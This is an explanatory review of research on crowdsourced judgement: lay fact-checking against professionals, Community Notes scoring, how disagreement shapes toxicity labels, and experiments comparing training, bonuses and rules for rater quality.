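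Liberal and conservative raters agreed more when they did research. The correlation between their average ratings rose from 0.82 without research to 0.88 when raters did their own searches and 0.90 with shared links. On political articles from Allen and colleagues' collection, it rose from 0.69 to 0.81 with their own searches and 0.79 with shared links. It hardly changed on the articles from Godel and colleagues' collection. Paying for accuracy also narrowed partisan gaps in experiments by Rathje and colleagues. But Allen and colleagues decided against a bonus for matching fact-checkers because it would make the crowd depend on the fact-checkers' judgement, and part of the appeal of a balanced crowd is that critics can't accuse it of inheriting their bias.

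Large mixed crowds also lose little accuracy compared with selected ones. With 26 raters per article, Allen and colleagues found that neither a crowd of Democrats nor a balanced crowd with above-average political knowledge matched the fact-checkers significantly better than an ordinary balanced crowd. Selecting such raters roughly halved the number needed to match a fact-checker, so it saves money but doesn't improve a large panel much.

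### Is fresh news harder?

Resnick and colleagues' data help test the explanations for Godel and colleagues' poor results. Their raters judged 98 of the same articles from low-quality sites, but weeks or months after publication. On these articles, it took 3.86 raters who did their own searches to equal one journalist, or 16.49 raters who did no research. The choice of articles alone therefore doesn't prevent a crowd from matching a professional.

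But the crowd kept up on these 98 articles because the journalists did worse. The journalists' ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with each other, compared with 0.65 for the whole set. Lay raters' ratings were also further from the journalists' than they were for the whole set, so both groups found these articles difficult.

Timing could still explain much of the difference. By the time Resnick and colleagues' raters searched, other outlets might have published corrections that didn't exist in the first 72 hours. Raters could work within that window, since each group of 18 typically finished an article in less than a day. A proper test would have raters and journalists judge the same articles immediately and again months later, with different people each time.

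### Rating politicians' claims

Single claims are in some ways a harder test than articles, because fact-checking organisations grade them on finer scales. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) tested raters on 120 statements by American politicians, which PolitiFact had graded on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true", and 60 Australian statements, which another fact-checking organisation had graded on three. Ten Mechanical Turk raters judged each statement on a three-level scale, ten more on a six-level scale and another ten on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters used a search engine that hid the two organisations' verdicts.

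The rating scale made little difference to how well the crowd matched the experts, though more people failed the quality checks on the 0–100 scale (22%) than on the three-level scale (12%). The method of pooling mattered more. The mean of the ten ratings followed the expert grades better than the median or the most common answer, both of which discard information about how far raters lean one way.

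Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.07 to 0.13. If we treat it as a rough estimate of the correlation between two raters, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of about 0.4 to 0.6 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Ten of Resnick and colleagues' own-search raters would reach 0.89. The low reliability may explain why the averages could not separate neighbouring grades such as "pants on fire" and "false". When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six grades into two, the crowd's average scores for true and false statements differed clearly.

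Their next experiment, *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), used 60 claims about COVID-19 from February to April 2020, again with ten raters per claim. Agreement was higher, at 0.15 to 0.3, and the average ratings again rose with PolitiFact's grades. The researchers conclude that the crowd can effectively detect misinformation about the pandemic.

This is true of the averages but not of individual raters. Raters chose the exact PolitiFact grade 13% to 21% of the time, depending on their politics, while guessing at random among the six grades would be right 17% of the time. Exact matching is a strict measure, since it counts "false" as wrong even if the official grade is "pants on fire". But a requester also can't tell from a significant difference between the average scores for true and false claims how many claims the crowd would misclassify.

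The raters also drew partly on the work of professional fact-checkers. They had to support each judgement with a link. The search engine hid PolitiFact, but nearly 19% of the links went to two other fact-checking sites, Snopes and FactCheck.org. A crowd can extend professional judgements to more claims in this way, but it would have less to draw on if the professionals stopped fact-checking.

Roitero and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 task three more times over four months, with new and returning raters, and found that time had a major effect on the quality of both groups' judgements. *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano's doctoral thesis (2023), reports that judgements improved over time. This fits the idea that crowds do worse on recent claims.

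A single score also doesn't show why a claim is misleading. The tap-water headline makes no false statement, so raters might disagree because some are judging its wording and others the impression it leaves. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had raters judge the same 180 political statements for overall truthfulness and on seven dimensions: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, informativeness and the speaker's trustworthiness. They found that the seven dimensions captured different information and helped to predict the experts' verdicts. But the experts gave only overall verdicts, which can't be used to check whether the crowd was right about a single dimension such as completeness.

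Extra questions don't always add information. The answers to Allen and colleagues' seven questions were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77 between any two. Seven answers from one person also can't replace answers from seven people, because all seven share that one person's errors.

### Community Notes

The largest real-world use of lay judgement is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and others rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

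The system does this with a model that predicts each rating. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives it as

**predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ**

where *μ* is the general level of ratings, *iᵤ* is how generous the rater is and *iₙ* is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a scale by the note's position. The model infers these positions from the ratings, and they tend to reflect politics. A note's status depends only on *iₙ*: X publishes the note if this is at least 0.40, and classes it as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Anything in between needs more ratings.

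Suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the scale and 10 are at −1, all are equally generous, and *μ* is 0.2. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an "unhelpful" one as 0. Ignoring the penalties that the real system uses to keep its estimates small, the model would treat two notes like this:

| | Raters at +1 who find it helpful | Raters at −1 who find it helpful | Share of all raters | iₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
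| Partisan note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.30 | No |
| Note with support on both sides | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.50 | Yes |

The partisan note easily wins a plain vote, but the model attributes much of its support to the raters' politics. Accounting for raters' politics guards against offsets in the error model that differ between the two sides, but it can't detect an error that both sides share.

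Requiring raters to agree keeps many good notes from appearing. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on participation in different languages, cites evidence that published notes tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. It also cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, also argue that requiring consensus causes difficulties on polarising topics, where corrections may matter most.

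Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that only about 10% of Community Notes on X are published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and people whose notes never appear may stop writing them. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no visible note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

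Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with a similar system in 2025. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that the system has more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, but that on Instagram, notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. In many cases nobody may have written a note, so the low coverage doesn't show that lay raters judged badly. But readers may take a missing warning as a sign that a post is true, a risk that Allen and colleagues also raise about professional fact-checking.

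Some helpful notes go unpublished because of the model that scores them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated notes whose true helpfulness was known. When every rater rated every note, the system left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. In more realistic simulations, where raters varied widely in how readily they called notes helpful, it left more than 80% unpublished.

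Other notes appear and then vanish as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that these notes had more polarised support and lower estimated helpfulness than notes that stayed up. Leaving out raters whose views differed from those of a note's early supporters raised the helpfulness estimates, especially for notes that had vanished. These raters may have been removing poor notes or voting down corrections that hurt their own side. Finding out which would require checking the notes against outside evidence, because the ratings are consistent with both.

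Volunteers on X also choose what to rate. Allen and colleagues instead assigned articles at random, which makes it harder for a coordinated group to target one item. The rule also depends on having raters from both sides. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language community may never have them, in which case even an accurate note will stay hidden.

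## What counts as a correct toxicity label when raters disagree?

Raters can check a headline about water quality against test results, but they can't look up how much contempt a comment section should tolerate. When they disagree about that, whether any of them is wrong depends on what the requester asked them to do.

### Apply a rule or give an opinion?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to handle such disagreements. In prescriptive labelling, the requester writes one standard and asks raters to apply it even if they would have chosen a different one. In descriptive labelling, the requester asks raters for their own opinions. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying which comments offend which people needs descriptive labels.

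The choice changes what an error is, and therefore which quality controls make sense:

| | Fixed rule | Own view |
|---|---|---|
| What is an error? | Misapplying the rule | Misreading the comment, clicking carelessly or hiding one's real opinion |
| What does disagreement mean? | Someone made a mistake, or the codebook has a gap | People may really differ, or some may be careless |
| Gold items and practice tests | Can cover the whole codebook | Should cover only items on which any careful reader would agree |
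| Agreement coefficient | A rough measure of quality | A measure of how divided opinion is, mixed with carelessness |
| Who should rate? | Anyone who can learn the rule | A sample of the people whose opinions matter |

Many requesters never make this choice. They ask whether a comment is toxic, add a short definition and hope that raters will share their understanding of it. In an experiment that suggests the consequences, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement and, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

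| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Raters given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their own opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. So a requester who provides only a definition is probably collecting personal opinions and treating them as if raters had applied a rule.

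The detailed guidelines clearly increased agreement among raters, but the experiment didn't measure whether raters applied them as the writers intended. Longer rules don't always increase agreement. In the civility experiment by Budak and colleagues, a codebook hardly changed it.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes checking how raters use a rule by having them record both a label and the guideline they relied on for each item. If one rater calls the "your lot" comment toxic because it insults a person and another because it attacks a group, the requester learns that they read it differently even though their labels match. If raters often can't find a guideline that fits, the codebook probably has a gap.

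### Who finds a comment toxic?

If raters are giving their own views, the label depends on who they are. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Mechanical Turk raters in the United States judge 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each comment received five ratings on a five-point scale, and all five were identical for only 15% of comments. The researchers chose many of the comments because they were likely to divide people, so ordinary comments would probably produce more agreement.

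They then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant. The last column converts the odds ratios into percentages, assuming that the comparison group calls 30% of comments toxic:

| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says religion is very important to them | Says it is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
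| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | Does not | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

There was no significant difference between men and women or between liberals and conservatives. Some of the other differences may come from careless rating rather than opinion. A rater who carelessly ticks the high end of every scale will seem to be very religious and to find everything toxic. Kumar and colleagues screened out people who failed an attention check, but that may not have caught every careless rater.

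Averages can also hide disagreements that cancel out. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, producing 382,500 sets of ratings. Two-thirds of the comments mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

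Overall, the control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were only 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The gaps were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 29% lower than the African American pool's. But on about one comment in eight, the control pool's average toxicity score differed from that of one of the other pools by at least a point on a four-point scale, and the control pool's score was higher about as often as it was lower.

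One comment read "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, objected to a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Greater sensitivity alone can't explain both results. Members of a targeted group may recognise both sympathy that outsiders mistake for an attack and attacks that outsiders miss.

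Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the largest gaps. With five raters per pool, chance alone will produce some large gaps. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two groups of five from the same population will differ by a point or more on about 11% of comments. Comparing two groups from the same pool would show how much of the observed 12% is due to identity.

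### Attitudes, race and gender

People from the same group can also have very different beliefs about offensive speech. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Mechanical Turk raters to judge 15 hand-picked posts, five of which were anti-Black. The raters also answered questions about their beliefs. These are the correlations with how racist they found the anti-Black posts:

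| Rater characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Being conservative rather than liberal | −0.44 |
| Being Black rather than White | Not significant |

Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than White raters did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. This difference is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1 in this sample. In a second experiment with 173 raters and 571 posts, people with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

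These correlations overstate how well attitudes predict a single label, because averaging a rater's answers to five posts removes some of the noise. But they suggest that a requester can recruit a racially balanced panel and still have little control over what it finds racist. They also point to a problem with own-view labelling, because a representative sample of the public includes people who deny that racism exists, and a requester who wants to protect the targets of racism may not want to count their labels.

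### How well does a group predict its members?

Even when groups of raters really do differ, knowing a rater's group may tell a requester little about that rater. In the best test of this, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (*Jury Learning*, 2022) trained AI models on Kumar and colleagues' data to predict how individual raters would score unseen comments on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What the model knew | Average error |
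|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's demographic groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual rater's other ratings | 0.61 |

Knowing someone's gender, race, politics and other group memberships reduced the error by 0.09 points. Knowing how that person had rated other comments reduced it by a further 0.20. Kumar and colleagues found something similar when they adjusted the threshold at which an existing model flagged comments. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each individual improved it by 86%.

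Group membership only weakly predicts a rater's label, even in an example that researchers chose to illustrate a group difference. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot replied cheerfully. Among the raters, 70% of the 23 Black people and 36% of the 25 White people called it unsafe. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 would be right 52% of the time, and guessing "unsafe" only for the Black raters would be right 67% of the time.

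*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) also found a small group effect in a related task, judging whether Reddit posts expressed distress. Its 321 raters, recruited on Prolific, judged posts from six communities, including ones for veterans, mothers and non-binary people. The odds of agreeing with the community's overall label were 1.18 times as high for raters who shared the community's identity as for outsiders, which would raise agreement from 70% to about 73%. Only the insiders knew which community a post came from, so part of the difference may come from that knowledge rather than from shared identity.

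### When the majority outvotes the people a comment targets

Small average differences can still decide a vote on particular comments. Suppose 100 people rate a comment that mocks a group to which 20 of them belong:

| Raters | Toxic | Not toxic | Share who say "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the targeted group | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 24 | 56 | 30% |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The majority label is "not toxic", although four-fifths of the people the comment targets disagree. A typical job would have only five raters for this comment. If the requester drew them at random from the 100, there would be a 32% chance that none belonged to the targeted group.

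Screening by agreement makes the imbalance worse. If the requester keeps only raters who matched the majority on this comment, 16 of the 20 targeted raters leave and the group's share of the pool falls from 20% to 7%. A more realistic screen does nearly as much damage. Suppose everyone rates 50 comments, of which 10 divide raters as this one does and 40 are clear enough that each rater matches the majority 90% of the time. Requiring raters to match the majority on at least 40 of the 50 would remove about 74% of the targeted raters and 8% of the others.

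The share of raters who would call the original comment toxic falls from 40% to about a third, only because the requester has removed the people best placed to know how the comment affects its targets.

Even researchers who want to record disagreement find it hard to avoid this kind of screening. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, including the lynching exchange. In one set, 123 Americans from varied backgrounds each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 of the raters for poor work. According to Homan and colleagues, the reasons for suspecting a rater included disagreeing with others unusually often, odd timing and giving the same answer repeatedly. The researchers then checked each suspected rater by hand, which is safer than an automatic cut-off but still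 relies on someone deciding which disagreements are reasonable.

These raters' majority label also differed from the label given by Google's safety experts for 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Whether the majority's labels were good depends on what the requester wanted them for. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so if the aim was to enforce company policy, the majority missed many violations. If the aim was to learn what the public thinks, the experts were just stricter than most people.

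### Publishing the spread of answers

A requester can avoid the vote by keeping everyone's answers. For the comment in the example, the published label would be the share of raters who called it toxic, which is 40% overall (80% of the targeted group and 30% of others). Anyone using the data could then see the disagreement and choose their own threshold for toxicity.

Estimating the share of people who find a comment toxic takes far more raters than most projects have. If 40% of a large population finds a comment toxic, exactly two raters in a panel of five will call it toxic only 35% of the time, and a majority will call it toxic 32% of the time. Kumar and colleagues chose five raters per comment after a pilot in which five ratings usually gave nearly the same result as ten. But the ten ratings included the first five, so the two results were bound to be similar. Breaking the answers down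 by group takes still more raters. If 80% of 20 raters from the targeted group call a comment toxic, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

A spread of ratings also mixes opinions with mistakes. Suppose 15 of 100 raters click at random, roughly the proportion that Aroyo and colleagues removed. On a comment that everyone else finds harmless, about seven or eight of the random clickers will choose "toxic", and the published label will look as if a small minority sincerely objected. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

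A moderator still has to decide whether to leave the comment up or take it down. Publishing the spread of ratings passes this decision to whoever uses the data, who may know less about the raters than the requester did.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues propose that whoever builds a toxicity filter should decide openly whose opinions it follows. Their system works like this:

1. An AI model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment.
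2. The user fills 12 jury seats by characteristics, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted scores within each.
4. The median of those averages is the verdict.

The user can also give more seats to the group that a comment is about. In the example above, the expected share of "toxic" votes is 47% when the targeted group has four seats and 51% when it has five. One extra seat changes the label, so whoever allocates the seats may in effect be choosing the verdict.

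Gordon and colleagues reply that every toxicity filter already has a jury, usually one that nobody chose. The raters in their dataset were 74% White. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the results. On average, these juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as a jury representative of the dataset would. Their decisions differed from a standard model's in 13.6% of cases.

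The choice of jurors may not account for all of that 13.6%. The jury system also predicts individual ratings better than the standard model, so it might have changed some decisions even with the original mix of raters. Running the jury system with that mix would separate the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed standard to check them against.

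Defining jury seats by race or gender can encourage users to treat a group as having one opinion, so the system predicts individual raters' labels and displays the differences between them. The predictions can still be wrong, and they are hard to check for small groups because the data used to test the system included only 54 Hispanic conservative men. Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms could blame the jury for unpopular decisions, and that storing raters' sexual orientation and other private details could expose them. Simulated jurors can't discuss a comment, so one who recognises a coded insult can't explain it to the rest.

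### Judging by precedent

Courts apply general rules to new situations partly by comparing them with earlier cases. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, adapts this method to labelling. A tool shows the rater past cases that may be relevant, and the rater picks some that should be treated like the new case and some that shouldn't. In Chen's experiment, raters who worked this way gave more consistent judgements.

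Precedents could help with the "your lot" comment if the codebook doesn't mention sneering but moderators have already ruled on similar remarks. They also record reasons that others can dispute. However, precedents preserve the opinions of the panel that decided the early cases. If that panel had no members of a targeted group, later raters will repeat its decisions more consistently, so the requester needs a way to overturn old rulings.

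### Is the rater unsure, or do raters disagree?

Chen also separates two problems that a single score can hide. Ambiguity, in this work, means that an individual rater is unsure, and disagreement means that different raters reach different conclusions. Raters show how unsure they are by marking a range on a scale instead of a single point. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 7 (extremely toxic), two comments might get these answers:

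| | First rater | Second rater | Midpoints | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 4 and 4 | Both are unsure |
| Comment B | 1 to 2 | 6 to 7 | 1.5 and 6.5 | Each is sure, but they disagree |

If raters could give only one number, they would appear to agree perfectly on a moderate score for Comment A. It actually needs more context, such as the story it appeared under or the comment it replied to. More context probably won't help with Comment B, because both raters already think they understand it. In Chen's workflow, ambiguous items get more context and raters discuss the disputed ones, which can lead to new guidelines.

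Discussion between raters makes sense if the aim is to agree on a fixed rule. If a survey asks for raters' own views, discussion could destroy the data, because people who give way no longer report what they thought. Asking raters for a range of scores works only if they know when they lack information. Someone who doesn't recognise a coded insult may confidently mark "1 to 2".

Harvey and colleagues name five sources of disagreement: vague codebooks, missing information, error, subjectivity and the rater's identity. All five can look identical in the final labels, and an agreement coefficient can't distinguish them. They need different remedies, though. Retraining may help with error, but it would only teach raters to hide a sincere difference of opinion.

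### The case for one standard

A platform that removes comments needs to treat similar comments the same way, and asking raters for their own views makes this difficult. If 40% of raters find a comment toxic and a majority vote of five raters decides its label, two identical copies sent to separate panels will get opposite labels 43% of the time. Adding raters would make the labels more consistent, but detailed guidelines can do this more cheaply. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, two raters with detailed guidelines would disagree on 6% of posts, compared with 26% for two raters giving their own views.

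People can also read a written rule and dispute it. If a platform's policy allows sneering at a group, critics can point to the sentence that allows it. They can't do this with a majority vote of anonymous raters, because nobody recorded the raters' reasons.

A fixed rule also makes it harder to excuse careless work as a different perspective. If threats of violence count as toxic under the rule, a rater who labels one "not toxic" has made a mistake, whatever her background. When raters label by their own views instead, researchers have to rely on weaker checks, such as repeating items or asking for reasons.

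The main objection to a fixed rule is that somebody has to choose it. If the people who write it don't recognise a form of abuse, raters will consistently miss it too, and agreement will be high. Röttger and colleagues warn that rule-writing can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. They also point out that no codebook covers everything. Facebook's leaked guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. When the rule doesn't cover a case, raters fall back on their own opinions, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of raters even for fixed-rule work.

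A requester who has to enforce a policy can use both kinds of labelling, one after the other. Before writing the rule, the requester could ask raters for their own views on a few hundred comments, including plenty of raters from the groups those comments target, to find out where people disagree. The requester could then decide the disputed cases openly, put the decisions and reasons in the codebook, and train raters to apply it. In the example of 100 raters, the codebook might say that mocking a group in this way is toxic. The 56 people outside the group who called the comment "not toxic" could keep their opinion, but they would have to label similar comments "toxic".

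## Which method does most when they are tested side by side?

A requester with a settled codebook still has to divide the budget between practice tests, bonuses, extra raters and screening. Experiments that test one method at a time are a poor guide, because a gain of three points on one task can't be compared with a gain of six on another. Most research has looked at a single aspect of quality control, according to *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 257 papers. But a few teams have tested several methods on the same items.

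### Thirty-four conditions on Mechanical Turk

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert collected 68,000 labels on Mechanical Turk for *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (2015), using 34 conditions with 40 raters in each and 50 items per rater. There were four tasks, each with five possible answers. Raters estimated how many people were in a photograph, judged how positive or negative a tweet was, picked the word that didn't belong in a list, or judged the credibility of a tweet about a news event. Another group had rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 7. The medians were 1, 2, 2 and 3, so that group did not consider even the credibility task very hard.

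The first three tasks had ten conditions each. There were five ways of admitting raters, each with and without a bonus:

- **No requirement:** anyone could take part.
- **Track record:** raters needed an approval rate of 95% and experience of more than 100 tasks.
- **Reading test:** raters read a paragraph of undergraduate difficulty and had to answer four of five questions correctly.
- **Training:** raters studied examples of the task and then had to label eight of ten practice items correctly.
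- **Reading test and training:** raters had to pass both.

The bonus doubled a rater's pay for closely matching the most common answers of the 39 other raters.

The reading test and the training both improved the labels. The bonus helped only in the simplest condition, and its effect was negligible when either the test or the training was also used. On the harder tasks, Mitra and colleagues put accuracy at 55–80% with no quality control and 65–90% with the test or the training.

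They measured accuracy both by match with the crowd's most common answer and by match with a reference label. The table gives Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the condition was related to a correct answer, from 0 (no relation) to 1. The values were calculated from their test statistics.

| Task | Source of the reference label | V, against the crowd | V, against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
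| People in photographs | The researchers | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment of tweets | An existing set of checked ratings | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Word that doesn't belong | The word a computer had inserted | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Mitra and colleagues class anything below 0.15 as very weak, though individual pairs of conditions can differ by more than these overall figures. With the photographs, the choice of method affected agreement with the crowd much more than agreement with the reference label.

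The reported tests also overstate significance, because they treat one person's 50 labels as independent. If the correlation between a rater getting one item right and getting another right is just 0.1, the test statistics are about six times too large. After that correction, the differences against the reference labels would be significant for sentiment but not for the other two tasks.

Some of the benefit of training may also have come from its pass mark. In the earlier example of a mixed pool of applicants, a pass mark raised average accuracy from 70% to 76% without anyone learning anything. The civility experiment let everyone continue, so it is better evidence that practice itself can help.

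### Paying for agreement, then measuring it

For the credibility task, Mitra and colleagues admitted only raters who had passed both the reading test and the training. They compared four schemes:

- a bonus for matching the majority, as before
- a bonus based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than raters predict
- a bonus for giving a label and a reason that other raters later chose as the most plausible
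- no bonus, with raters choosing the most plausible of the labels and reasons that the previous group had given

The four schemes did not differ significantly when measured against expert labels from three university librarians. Raters matched the crowd most often under the majority bonus and least often under the Bayesian Truth Serum, with the other two schemes level in between.

Mitra and colleagues call the majority bonus the winning strategy, but it won on agreement with the majority, which is what it paid raters for. Suppose 60% of raters find a tweet credible and the librarians do not. If the bonus leads some of the other 40% to give the majority answer, agreement with the majority rises and agreement with the librarians falls. The Bayesian Truth Serum is meant to stop raters from hiding minority views, so if it worked, they would match the majority less often. Its last place is therefore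 not evidence that it produced worse labels.

The comparison with the librarians doesn't prove the schemes are equally good either. It used only 50 tweets, and the crowd's answers correlated with the librarians' at just 0.4 to 0.45.

Mitra and colleagues also conclude that screening and training do more than the Bayesian Truth Serum. This experiment can't show that, because the raters in the truth-serum group had passed the same screening and training as everyone else. The credibility task, the hardest of the four, also had no group without screening and training, so we don't know whether they helped there.

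### Writing questions instead of labelling

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) compared four procedures on a different kind of work. People on Mechanical Turk, randomly assigned to one of the procedures, read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers wanted questions that humans could answer but AI models could not.

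In the two procedures with training, writers took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three rounds. After each round they received feedback, and only the best 80% could continue. Of the 150 people who completed the tutorial, 20% reached the final round. Experts judged the questions in one procedure, while the best writers took over most of the judging in the other.

The table shows how far two language models of the time, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, fell short of human accuracy, counting only questions where all the human checkers agreed.

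| Procedure | RoBERTa's gap, in points | UnifiedQA's gap, in points | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write questions | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Write questions and explain them | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
| Training, judged mostly by other writers | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Training, judged by experts | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

The two training procedures had nearly the same steps, so the quality of the judging probably explains most of the difference in their results. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 among the experts and 0.33 among the writers who acted as judges. Noisy judgements give people misleading feedback and send the wrong people through to the next round. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

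Asking for explanations did not help, perhaps because nobody checked them. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial.

The advantage of expert training also depends on discarding disputed questions. When Nangia and colleagues included them, UnifiedQA's gap was 3.0 points with expert training and 3.3 without any. All the checkers agreed on 58% of expert-trained writers' questions and 71% of untrained writers' questions. Each undisputed question therefore cost about $6.40 with expert training and $2.50 without, excluding the checkers' pay. The models date from around 2020, so we can't infer much about current AI from the size of the gaps, but the comparison between procedures is still useful.

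### Clearer rules or a bonus?

Laux and colleagues tested instructions against a bonus in a randomised experiment with 307 people on Prolific. Each person looked at 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether a wheelchair user could get in without meeting a barrier. One group had only a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. A second group had complete rules, which allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. A third group had an incomplete version of these rules.

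Accuracy was 74.9% with the vague standard, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 85.6% with complete ones. Half the participants could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. This bonus made much less difference: accuracy was 80.1% for those who could earn it and 78.2% for the rest. The group with both complete rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7%.

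The answer key followed the complete rules, so it counted a ramp without a handrail as a barrier. Raters with the vague standard could not know this, however hard they tried. In the error model, they shared a group offset that only information could remove.

In an experiment by Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, the bonus did more than the instructions. On Prolific, 3,003 people in the UK each judged whether one Facebook post about science was valid. The posts came from unfamiliar sources, and participants could leave the page to search. Some first saw tips from professional fact-checkers, such as checking what other websites say and looking beyond the first search results. Some could double their 70p fee by answering correctly. The table shows how many did so:

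| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Tips | 66.2% | 72.9% |

The improvement from the tips was not statistically significant on this measure, although they increased people's reported use of the search techniques more than the bonus did. People who saw only the tips spent a median of 34 seconds on the post, compared with 33 seconds for people who got neither the tips nor the bonus. The bonus alone raised this to 48 seconds, and the bonus and tips together raised it to 58. Most people probably knew how to look something up, but had little reason to do it carefully for a flat fee.

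The bonus was less useful when raters had an easier clue. In Panizza and colleagues' first experiment, some posts came from well-known outlets such as the BBC. People with no aid were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 80.1% with the bonus, and the difference was not significant.

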